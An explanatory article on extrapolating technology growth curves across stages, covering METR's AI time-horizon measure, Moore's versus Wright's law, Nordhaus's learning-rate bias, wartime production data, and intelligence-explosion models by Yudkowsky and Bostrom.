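# Extrapolating growth curves from early progress to later stages with different rates of improvement

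## What it means to carry a growth curve into a later stage

In technology forecasting, a growth curve is a formula that describes how a measure of progress, such as the number of transistors on a chip, has changed over time. A forecaster picks the formula that best fits the past data, estimates its parameters, and uses it to calculate values for future dates. In computing, this has sometimes worked for decades without any theory to explain the pace of progress.

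Extrapolating a growth curve relies on the causes of progress staying as they were. A *stage* is a period in which those causes (who does the research, with what resources) stay roughly the same or change at a steady rate. Extending a curve to a later date within one stage is plain extrapolation. Using a curve from one stage to predict another is a *transfer*, and it requires an assumption that the fitted curve does not contain. Two transfers are common in writing on AI. The first uses the record of computing progress made by human engineers to predict progress if AI systems did the engineering. The second uses progress from years of rising spending on AI research to predict progress once spending rises more slowly, and forecasters disagree about what would happen then.

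### The shapes a growth curve can take

The level of the quantity at time $t$ is $y(t)$. Its proportional growth rate is the fraction by which it grows per unit of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double.

*Exponential* growth has a constant doubling time $T$:

$$y(t) = y_0 \, 2^{t/T}$$

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Most of the famous trends in computing are exponential, or close enough that people draw them as straight lines.

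Growth is *superexponential* when the doubling time keeps shrinking, so that the line on the logarithmic chart bends upward. One simple formula is

$$y(t) = y_0 \, e^{gt + at^2/2}, \quad a > 0$$

in which the proportional growth rate starts at $g$ and climbs steadily, by $a$ per unit of time. This curve gets very steep, but it has a finite value at every date.

*Hyperbolic* growth is the superexponential kind that does reach infinity at a finite date, $t^*$:

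$$y(t) = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) describes how such a curve could arise. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months under human researchers, and then the researchers themselves start running on the computers they improve. The next doubling takes 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. (If the researchers speed up continuously instead of once per doubling, the same assumptions give about 26 months.) Yudkowsky does not offer this as a quantitative forecast, since real machines would run into physical limits. The example does show how quickly exponential growth becomes faster than exponential when its output feeds back into its own production.

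*Logistic* growth has a ceiling, $K$, and traces an S:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-g(t - t_m)}}$$

Here $t_m$ is the date at which the quantity reaches half its ceiling. The proportional growth rate is $g(1 - y/K)$, so the doubling time lengthens as the quantity approaches its ceiling, and once it passes $K/2$ it cannot double again. While a logistic quantity climbs from a ten-thousandth of its ceiling to a twentieth, which is about nine doublings, its growth rate falls by less than 5%. With ordinary noise in the data, nobody could tell that stretch from an exponential. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, discusses this problem on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the abilities of AI models. METR sees no slowdown in its data that would justify a logistic fit, and it adds that when a logistic is fitted to only the early part of the curve,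 small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

Past data can still rule out some curve shapes. METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential fits for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential matched far better than the other two. But whether the exponential continues into a later stage depends on what kept the growth rate steady, which this comparison doesn't show.

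### Rate, input and difficulty

Progress of this sort comes from people and machines working on improvements. *Research input* is the labour, computing power or money that goes into that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), an account of the company's own research, similarly describes coding agents, data, human labour and compute as inputs that research converts into an output, better models.

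*Difficulty* is the amount of research input that the next proportional improvement takes, given the level already reached. The two combine in a simple relation:

$$\text{proportional rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{research input}}{\text{difficulty}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{R(t)}{D(y)}$$

If a company employs 100 engineers, and each doubling of its chips' performance takes 1,800 engineer-months of work, then a doubling takes 18 months. If that continues, performance grows exponentially.

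If each doubling instead takes twice as much work as the last (1,800 engineer-months, then 3,600, then 7,200), and the company doubles its staff each time, from 100 to 200 to 400, a doubling still takes 18 months. The two companies have identical charts of performance against date, although progress is getting harder at only one of them. A curve over calendar time shows only the ratio of input to difficulty, and many combinations of the two give the same ratio.

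In the relation, input $R(t)$ depends on the date, while difficulty $D(y)$ depends on the level reached. Engineers who work faster therefore encounter the difficulty of higher levels sooner. A forecaster who assumes faster research also has to make an assumption about difficulty at levels that nobody has yet reached.

The relation simplifies by counting one engineer working at double speed as two engineers. This is reasonable for time spent thinking, but much less so for time spent waiting on a furnace or a shipment. Yudkowsky raises the same complication when he notes that fast engineers may also need tools and instruments that keep pace with them.

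### One history and three forecasts

The company with 100 engineers has steadily doubled performance every 18 months. Suppose its engineers then become twice as fast, so that they do the work of 200. The predicted growth in performance over the next 36 months depends on what the forecaster assumes.

| Assumption about the later stage | Engineer-months per doubling | Months per doubling | Growth in 36 months |
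|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar trend holds | 3,600 | 18 | 4-fold |
| Effort drives progress; difficulty is unchanged | 1,800 | 9 | 16-fold |
| Effort drives progress; difficulty jumps fourfold | 7,200 | 36 | 2-fold |

All three forecasts fit the early data equally well because they differ only in what happens after the data end. A longer early record or a more careful fit would therefore not help to choose between them. Even if a forecaster estimated the early doubling time to within a week, with a tight confidence interval, the highest forecast would still be eight times the lowest. The interval covers only the error in the slope, while the spread comes from an assumption about difficulty that the slope can't be used to check.

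Keeping the calendar trend is less cautious than it looks, because it requires an assumption that the chart doesn't contain. As the table shows, the 18-month doubling time holds only if each doubling starts taking twice as much work at the moment the engineers double their speed. That could happen, but it is a definite claim about difficulty and needs a reason, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil found when Yudkowsky questioned him about his own chart. Unchanged difficulty and the fourfold jump are assumptions too. Evidence for any of them has to come from outside the chart, such as records of how much work each past doubling took or occasions when the number of engineers changed abruptly.

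### Two measures: Moore's law and the time horizon

Two real measures carry much of the argument about AI, and they are quite different kinds of thing.

*Moore's law*, named after the engineer Gordon Moore, originally described how many transistors manufacturers fit into a given area of chip. People also use the name for related trends, especially computing performance per dollar. Yudkowsky includes operations per second and disk space per dollar, with doubling times estimated at anywhere from twelve months to three years. These trends can improve at different rates, so anyone forecasting from Moore's law has to specify which one they mean. Each trend measures something at least close to a physical count or a price.

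The *time horizon* is METR's measure of AI ability, and it takes more explaining. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that range from a second of human work to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. For every model the researchers fitted a curve to its chance of success:

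$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

In this formula, $t$ is the task's length in human time, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The logistic function here describes a single model's success across task lengths and implies nothing about whether progress over the years is logistic. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. In Kwa and colleagues' data, it is between one-sixth and one-quarter of the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its comparison.

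A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average success rate across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its own horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

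Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, unlike Moore's law, the horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct physical measurement. When they refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step in task difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Task difficulty is separate from how hard the models are to improve, but it still matters for extending the line, because equal distances on the logarithmic chart need not be equal gains in ability.

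Individual horizons are also rough. METR (2026) put the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human timings and found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47% but barely affect the doubling time. The writer Ramez Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the horizon measures performance on benchmarks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work.

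The tasks change as well. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, and by May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's November update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. A forecaster who combines the new measurements with the old ones has to check whether a bend in the curve comes from the models or from the change in tasks.

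*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, applies plain extrapolation to this measure. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and extends the line until it crosses a human workday, workweek, workmonth and workyear. The paper says that these dates hold only if the fitted trend continues, and that a successful test on past models cannot validate the future path. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review of AI forecasts, also says that it largely assumes investment and scaling will persist. It lists things that could stop them, including tighter credit, a shortage of computing power and regulation.

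The stage may already be changing, toward faster progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of November 2026, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that progress there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. If they are right, extending the older trend at Anthropic now means carrying it into a stage with a different rate of improvement. A doubled rate also means that research input there has recently grown faster than difficulty. It is harder to say how much each grew, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report.

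## Measuring progress against time, production or research effort

METR's researchers found faster progress per month at Anthropic. AI models did much of the extra work, so progress per unit of research effort may have stayed the same or fallen, and a chart of progress against effort might show no acceleration.

The variable on a growth curve's horizontal axis determines which rate of improvement a forecaster extrapolates to the next stage. If the variable is time, that rate is the improvement per year. If it is cumulative production (the total number of units an industry has ever made), the rate is the improvement per doubling of that total, and a forecast for 2035 depends on how many units the industry will have made by then.

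### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law makes cost fall exponentially with time:

$$c(t) = B e^{-mt}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one unit, $B$ is a constant and $m$ is the proportional rate at which cost falls. The formula also applies outside computing. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied it to 53 technologies, each with its own value of $m$.

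Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed the main rival in 1936. In Wright's law, also called the experience curve, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, $x$:

$$c(x) = B x^{-w}$$

Each doubling of $x$ multiplies cost by $2^{-w}$. Wright found that aircraft costs fell by about 20% per doubling, so $w$ is about 0.32. The usual explanation is that workers and managers improve with practice. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied the manufacture of a fixed design and left out improvement through new designs.

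Under Moore's law, the cost of a product would keep falling even if the industry shut its factories, while under Wright's law it would stay the same. Neither prediction is quite believable, because time and cumulative production are both proxies for the work people do to improve the product.

### Why both laws fit the same records

Industries rarely shut their factories, and while they grow steadily the laws are very hard to tell apart. The researcher Devendra Sahal explained why. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate $g$:

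$$x(t) = A e^{gt}, \quad \text{so that} \quad t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{x}{A}$$

Putting this expression for $t$ into Moore's law gives

$$c = B e^{-mt} = B\left(\frac{x}{A}\right)^{-m/g}$$

This is Wright's law with $w = m/g$. The same record therefore gives a straight line whether the forecaster plots log cost against the date or against log cumulative production, and a good fit on one chart guarantees a good fit on the other.

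Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how much this matters in practice. They collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, from transistors to aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. This is crude, because a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from earlier ones, but it let them pool very different products.

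They compared six laws by *hindcasting*. For a given past year, they fitted each law to the data up to that year, forecast the cost in a later year, and compared the forecast with the recorded cost. They repeated this across all the records and built a statistical model of how errors grew as forecasts extended further ahead. Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, the six included Wright's law with a one-year lag and Goddard's law, in which cost depends on annual production through economies of scale. A fifth law combined annual with cumulative production, and a sixth combined cumulative production with time.

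Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worst at short forecast horizons. At long horizons, the law combining annual and cumulative production did worst, and Moore's law was also somewhat weak. But the differences between laws were small, and errors varied about ten times more between technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when a forecast from either Wright's or Moore's law has a large error, the other law's forecast usually has a similar error in the same direction.

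The law that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the ranking. This is unsurprising given Sahal's algebra. If production grows exponentially, time and the log of cumulative production rise together, so the fit can barely separate their effects, and a little noise can greatly change the estimate of each.

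They also checked Sahal's explanation directly. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every record, and the fitted Wright exponents were close to $m/g$. The near-tie between the laws therefore reflects a sample in which production mostly grew at a steady rate, and is poor evidence that the choice of axis would still matter little after production changed pace. The comparison may also slightly favor Wright's law, because its forecasts take production as given, whereas a real forecaster has to predict production too.

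### When production changes pace

If a technology's cost falls 10% a year while its cumulative production grows 20% a year (all rates here compound continuously), its Wright exponent is 10/20, or 0.5. Suppose growth in cumulative production then slows to 5% a year. Under Wright's law, cost now falls by 0.5 × 5%, or 2.5%, a year, while under Moore's law it still falls by 10%. Ten years after the slowdown, cost is about 78% of what it was when growth slowed under Wright's law, and 37% under Moore's.

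Because cumulative production is a running total, only a severe shock could change its growth rate that abruptly. For the rate to fall from 20% to 5% at once, the industry would have to cut its annual output by three quarters. If annual output merely stopped growing, the total would still triple in ten years. The table gives the cost after ten years, as a share of its starting level, for several production paths.

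| Annual production from now on | Cumulative production after ten years | Cost by Wright's law | Cost by Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 20% a year | 7.4 times today's | 37% | 37% |
| Stays at today's level | 3 times | 58% | 37% |
| Drops by three quarters, then grows 5% a year | 1.6 times | 78% | 37% |
| Doubles at once, then grows 40% a year | 55 times | 14% | 37% |

The last row matters to anyone who hopes to speed up progress by buying more of the product. Under Moore's law the buying programme has no effect on cost, while Wright's law predicts a cost little more than a third as high.

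METR's chart plots AI models' time horizons against their release dates, so extending its line forecasts AI ability from the date alone, as Moore's law does for the number of transistors on a chip. The forecast for a future date is the same whether AI companies double their spending or halve it.

### How outside progress inflates the learning rate

The obvious way to find the exponent in Wright's law is to read it off the slope of the chart. Energy models often use such slopes to justify early investment in technologies that are still expensive. *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus, 2014) argues that this is dangerous because the slope mixes learning with two other effects. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to experience with the product, such as inventions in other industries, and lower costs attract buyers, which raises production.

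His algebra is short. Let the true cost function be

$$c_t = c_0\, x_t^{-b}\, e^{-ht}$$

where $b$ is the true learning exponent and $h$ is the rate of *exogenous* progress, meaning all cost decline that does not come from experience. If production grows steadily at rate $g$, so does cumulative production, and cost falls at the rate

$$p = h + bg$$

Price moves in proportion to cost, and buyers respond to price. Let $\varepsilon$ be the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which demand rises when price falls 1%), and let $z$ be the rate at which demand would grow at constant prices. Then

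$$g = z + \varepsilon p$$

Solving the two equations together gives

$$p = \frac{h + bz}{1 - \varepsilon b}, \qquad g = \frac{z + \varepsilon h}{1 - \varepsilon b}$$

The slope that a forecaster reads off the experience curve is the ratio of these two rates:

$$\beta = \frac{p}{g} = \frac{h + bz}{z + \varepsilon h}, \qquad \beta - b = \frac{h(1 - \varepsilon b)}{z + \varepsilon h}$$

The slope equals the true exponent if there is no exogenous progress ($h = 0$). Otherwise it is too high whenever $\varepsilon b$ is below 1. With demand growing independently of cost, the model has a steady growth path only under this condition, because at higher values falling costs raise demand and rising demand lowers costs without limit. So in this model exogenous progress always makes learning look stronger than it is.

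Nordhaus (2011), an earlier summary under the same title, works through an example with $\varepsilon = 1$, $z$ at 4% a year and $h$ at 1% a year. If there is no learning, cost falls 1% a year and output grows 5%, so the chart shows an exponent of 0.2, or a 13% fall in cost per doubling. If the true exponent is 0.25, the chart shows 0.4.

This error does no harm while output keeps growing at its old rate, but it matters once someone uses the curve to forecast costs at a different growth rate. Suppose that in the case without learning, a government's purchases raise the growth of output from 5% to 10% a year. The fitted exponent of 0.2 implies that cost will now fall 2% a year, but it keeps falling 1% a year because experience was not causing the decline.

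In Nordhaus's regressions on real data, only 4 of 34 US industry groups had learning exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. When he added a time trend, the new exponents had a correlation of just 0.009 with the old ones. For US business outside farming as a whole, adding the trend raised the exponent from 0.28 to 2.15, at which each doubling of cumulative output would cut cost by more than three quarters. His algebra implies that correcting the bias should lower the exponent, so the rise is better evidence that the estimates are unstable than that they are too high. Whole industries are also a coarse unit for measuring learning, although Nordhaus defends using them because their output and price data are unusually good.

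### A surge in demand that falling costs did not cause

To separate $b$ from $h$, a researcher needs a period in which the pace of production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used US military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered equipment to meet battlefield needs, and American factories made roughly two thirds of everything both sides produced. By March 1942 the official criteria for placing contracts put speed of delivery first and no longer included price.

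Orders also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so production did not grow exponentially. For example, Ford began producing its M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling almost throughout. This is evidence against Goddard's law, which predicts that cost would have risen again as monthly output shrank. But data from one car model cannot show whether experience or the passing of time reduced the hours, because both kept increasing.

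For that, the researchers pooled many products in three sets of data. They related the monthly change in log cost to the monthly change in the log of cumulative production:

$$\Delta \log c_{i,t} = -a - b\,\Delta \log x_{i,t} + \text{error}$$

The subscript $i$ marks the product. The learning exponent $b$ is the effect of experience, and $a$ is a time trend, the monthly fall in cost that would have happened without any gain in experience. Dividing $a$ by the average monthly fall in cost gives the share due to time, and the rest is due to experience. For the unit-cost data, which had only two dates per product, the researchers used the change between those dates.

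| Data | Learning exponent | Time trend, per month | Share credited to experience | Share credited to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit: 152 series, mostly aircraft | 0.22 | 2.2% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit cost: early and late figures for 523 products | 0.055 | 0.4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices: monthly indices for 7 branches of the War Department | 0.11 | 0.4% | 46% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally, and the published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. This is useful for policy because it means that, even after allowing for reverse causation, buying more of a product can lower its cost.

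The even split is only approximate, though. The labour data are the strongest, with 2,830 monthly changes and clear effects for both variables. But the *Online Appendix* (2021) reports that using the previous month's experience instead of the current month's halved the learning exponent to 0.11 and raised the time trend to 3.6% a month, which would attribute more than half of the decline to time. In the contract-price data, neither effect was statistically significant in the main regression, and the effect of experience disappeared when each branch could have its own time trend.

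Another weak point is prewar experience. Wright's law needs the total number of units ever made, and nobody had that number for each product. Manufacturers had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that earlier experience with each model equaled a fifth of its wartime output. Their estimates for other products are rougher. If prewar experience were actually 20 times lower than estimated for every product in the contract-price data, time would account for the whole decline in prices. The researchers consider errors larger than a factor of 5 highly unlikely, which seems fair for the data as a whole, though they accept that estimates for individual products could be far off.

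Even this rough result is enough to change a forecast. If half of the 10% annual fall in cost in the earlier example is due to time and half to experience, the time trend is 5% a year and the learning exponent is 0.25. If the growth of cumulative production slows from 20% to 5% a year, cost falls 5% + 1.25% = 6.25% a year. After ten years it is at 54% of its starting level, compared with 37% under Moore's law and 78% under Wright's. There is no reason to think that the wartime proportions hold for solar panels or computer chips, but a forecaster who uses either law alone is assuming that the whole decline is due to time or that the whole decline is due to experience.

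### Research effort as the axis

The wartime factories mostly made products with fixed designs. The design of Boeing's B-17 bomber was settled after the first 134 of 6,981 aircraft, and later changes were small. Lafond and colleagues say this limits how far their results apply to industries that make a succession of designs. The chip and AI industries are of this kind. A chip maker can learn a great deal about manufacturing by making a million copies of one chip and still need a research programme to design the next.

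The study also has no monthly figures for research on each product, although military research grew very fast during the war. If research lowered costs, some of its effect may be included in the time trend and some in the learning exponent, which would then reflect more than practice on the factory floor. According to the study's review of earlier work, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found that, at one chemical company, cost followed production most closely for products on which the company had run specific research projects. Expected production had apparently guided the research. According to the same review, Funk and Magee found significant progress in technologies that had not yet reached the market, before any commercial production had taken place.

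The time trend needs the same caution because it includes the effects of whatever people outside the production line were doing during those years, including research in other industries and improvements in materials. It therefore measures progress at the wartime level of outside effort. If that effort later shrank, or if machines multiplied it, there would be no particular reason to expect the old monthly rate to continue. The trend is a reasonable guide when a policy affects one product, because most outside effort stays the same. It is less reliable when a change affects research across the whole economy.

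For a technology that improves mainly through research, it makes sense to put research effort itself on the horizontal axis. Let $E$ be the cumulative research effort to date, so that $dE/dt$ is the research input $R$. Dividing the earlier relation between improvement, input and difficulty by $R$ removes the date:

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{R}{D(y)} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dE} = \frac{1}{D(y)}$$

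On a chart of log performance against cumulative effort, the slope at each level is the inverse of the difficulty there. The two chip companies had identical charts against the date, but their charts against effort differ. The company with a constant staff of 100 completes its first three doublings at 1,800, 3,600 and 5,400 cumulative engineer-months, so its line is straight. The company that keeps doubling its staff completes them at 1,800, 5,400 and 12,600, so its line flattens.

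Such a chart requires a record of research effort, which is much harder to assemble than a record of prices or dates, though economists have reconstructed one for semiconductors. Even with a good record, a forecaster would face Nordhaus's problem again. Companies hire more researchers when progress is profitable, and ideas also arrive from outside regardless of what the companies spend. If research effort has also grown exponentially, its effect is as hard to separate from a time trend as the effect of cumulative production was.

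A similar study of research effort would need a sudden change in research funding, made for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going, that lasted longer than the war did. The wartime data cover less than six years. That is long enough to see costs respond to a surge in orders, but research often takes years to affect a product, and a short surge in funding may end before further improvement becomes noticeably harder.

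## The difficulty curve hidden in a fitted trend

In 2001, Ray Kurzweil had a chart that extended Moore's law past the points where a $1,000 computer would be as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky met him that year and asked whether it made sense to keep extending a trend set by human engineers once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power.

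Kurzweil answered that Moore's law would continue precisely because superintelligent machines would make it possible to develop the technology it required. He also seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at solving problems, so the dates on the chart would still hold. This account comes from Yudkowsky, who published it 12 years later. He stresses that Kurzweil was replying off the cuff and may have changed his view since, and he could not find the exact chart again. The answer is therefore a poor guide to what Kurzweil thought, but it is a definite claim about difficulty whose consequences can be worked out.

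Let $S$ be computing speed relative to its level on the day machines take over chip research. If they do all the research, and think faster in proportion to $S$, then research input is proportional to $S$ too. Speed keeps doubling every 18 months only if

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{S}{D(S)} = \frac{\ln 2}{18}, \quad \text{so that} \quad D(S) = \frac{18}{\ln 2}\,S$$

Each doubling of speed has to make the next doubling take twice as much work. Yudkowsky tests this on an extreme case. He argues that minds a million times faster than ours are physically possible, partly because signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. On Kurzweil's chart, a team of these minds would still need 18 months for the next doubling, which is 1.5 million years of their time.

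### Researchers who run on the chips they improve

The opposite assumption, that difficulty stays the same, gives Yudkowsky's example of researchers who move to the new chips after each doubling. Their doublings add up to

$$18\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 36 \text{ months}$$

This arithmetic is older than Yudkowsky's paper. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help improve AI, traces it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described a similar model in 1985. If the first doubling takes two years, speed in that model becomes infinite after four years.

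The researchers could also move to faster chips continuously. Let $\tau$ be the time they experience, in months. Speed doubles every 18 months of $\tau$, and $\tau$ passes $S$ times as fast as calendar time:

$$\frac{dS}{d\tau} = \frac{\ln 2}{18}\,S, \qquad \frac{d\tau}{dt} = S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{18}\,S^2$$

Starting from $S = 1$, the solution is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 - \frac{\ln 2}{18}\,t}$$

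which becomes infinite at $t = 18/\ln 2$, or about 26 months. The ten-month gap between the two versions comes from when the researchers speed up. In the stepwise version they work at their original speed for the whole first doubling, and get nothing from the better chips until it ends. In the continuous version they benefit from every small improvement at once, so the first doubling takes 13 months. Every later doubling shrinks by the same proportion, and so does the total.

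Real chips arrive in generations, so the stepwise version is closer to how the industry works. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*. Here, a cycle consists of designing a chip, making it and moving the researchers onto it. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total. If each generation doubles the speed but no generation can take less than three months, speed ends up doubling every three months but never becomes infinite.

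The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the date stays finite even if Moore's law is not exponential. In his version, it is enough for speed to grow as the square of the number of generations, but linear growth is too slow. In the linear case, speed is 1, 2, 3, 4 times the original, and the generations take 18, 9, 6 and 4.5 months. The series starts like Yudkowsky's, but its total grows without limit. The linear case is also Kurzweil's answer in another form, because each doubling of speed takes twice as many generations of work as the last, and growth over calendar time approaches an exponential.

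### Bostrom's recalcitrance model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives another version in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He replaces speed with intelligence, $I$, and writes its rate of change as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{\mathcal{R}}$$

Here $O$ is *optimization power*, the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and $\mathcal{R}$ is *recalcitrance*, the effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. Difficulty, as used so far, is the effort per *proportional* improvement, so the two differ by a factor of $I$:

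$$D(I) = I \cdot \mathcal{R}(I)$$

Bostrom supposes that outside researchers apply a constant effort $c$ and that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, which he describes as roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. A quantity that keeps doubling gains more units each month than the month before. If effort is constant, the effort per unit must therefore be falling, in proportion to $1/I$:

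$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c}{1/I} = cI$$

Recalcitrance that falls as $1/I$ is a less optimistic assumption than it sounds, because multiplying it by $I$ gives a constant difficulty. Each doubling then takes as much work as the last, which is what Yudkowsky assumed. Bostrom also works through a case with constant recalcitrance, in which the AI does all the research and intelligence grows exponentially. Difficulty in that case rises in proportion to intelligence, as in Kurzweil's answer.

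The model changes at what Bostrom calls the crossover, where the system contributes as much effort as everyone else together. Beyond it, total effort is $c + I$, and he assumes that recalcitrance keeps falling as before, so $dI/dt = (c + I)I$. With $I$ measured in multiples of its crossover level, and the 18-month doubling put in, this becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{18}\left(I + I^2\right), \quad I(0) = 1 \qquad \Longrightarrow \qquad \frac{I}{1 + I} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot 2^{t/18}$$

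The left side of the solution is the system's share of the total effort. It starts at a half and doubles in 18 months, reaching 1, where $I$ is infinite. Intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months. Both times match the book's. The thousandfold increase comes at 17.97 months, compared with 17.9 in the book.

| Assumption | First doubling | Second | Third | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rises in proportion to speed (Kurzweil's answer) | 18 months | 18 | 18 | Never |
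| Constant difficulty, researchers speed up after each doubling | 18 months | 9 | 4.5 | 36 months |
| Constant difficulty, researchers speed up continuously | 13 months | 6.5 | 3.2 | 26 months |
| Constant difficulty, AI adds to a constant outside effort (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 4.7 | 2.7 | 18 months |

Bostrom's version is the fastest because total effort has already doubled by the time he starts counting, and the outside researchers keep working. He offers the scenarios only as illustrations and expects physical limits to stop growth before anything becomes infinite. He claims that a strong feedback loop tends to make progress faster than it would otherwise be.

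### Any history of effort fits the same chart

Every forecast in the table starts from an 18-month doubling time. The chart of past progress gives no reason to prefer one over another, because any assumed history of research input can be paired with a difficulty curve that reproduces the observed trend exactly.

The proof is short. Let $y(t)$ be the observed trend. As long as it keeps rising, it passes each level only once, so each level $y$ has its own date, $t(y)$. Let $g(t)$ be the proportional growth rate at each date. Now choose any positive history of research input, $R(t)$, and define

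$$D(y) = \frac{R(t(y))}{g(t(y))}$$

At every date, input divided by difficulty then equals $g$, the observed growth rate. Every point on the chart is therefore consistent both with research input that never changed and with input that grew a millionfold.

For an exponential trend the hidden curve has a simple form. If the quantity doubles every $T$ months and research input doubles every $u$ months, then

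$$D(y) \propto y^{\,b}, \qquad b = \frac{T}{u}$$

If AI researchers then take over with the same total input as the people they replace, and speed up continuously as chips improve, the growth rate becomes proportional to $S^{1-b}$. For $b$ below 1, speed becomes infinite after $26/(1-b)$ months. The next table applies this to one past trend, a steady 18-month doubling, and assumes that the difficulty curve keeps its shape after the takeover.

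| Research input in the past | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Forecast once AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same | Infinite after 26 months |
| Doubled every 5 years | 1.23 times | Infinite after 37 months |
| Doubled every 3 years | 1.41 times | Infinite after 52 months |
| Doubled every 18 months | 2 times | Still doubles every 18 months |
| Doubled every year | 2.8 times | Slows: doublings take 22, 30 and 43 months |

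Forecasters who agree on every past data point can therefore disagree about whether progress would explode, carry on or slow down. A record of research input would show which difficulty curve applied in the past, but not whether that curve will continue smoothly.

Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with the industry's expectations of Moore's law, while the underlying difficulty curve grew steeper or shallower in a much less regular way. If so, the trend looks smooth because managers changed spending to offset changes in difficulty. Somebody at Intel would have had to make those decisions, so the idea is testable in principle, but Yudkowsky did not see how to check it with easily available data.

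### Would difficulty jump just as AI arrived?

In his reply to Kurzweil, Yudkowsky pictures Moore's law as the speed at which human engineers climbed some curve of difficulty, so faster engineers should climb it faster. (Economists call the underlying worry the Lucas critique: a relation observed under one policy may not hold after the policy changes.) For the calendar trend to hold anyway, chips would have to become much harder to improve just when AIs started doing the research. He calls this an unsupported "miraculous irregularity" of the curve. Difficulty might still rise at some unrelated later date, but the AI researchers would already have made whatever improvements were available before the rise.

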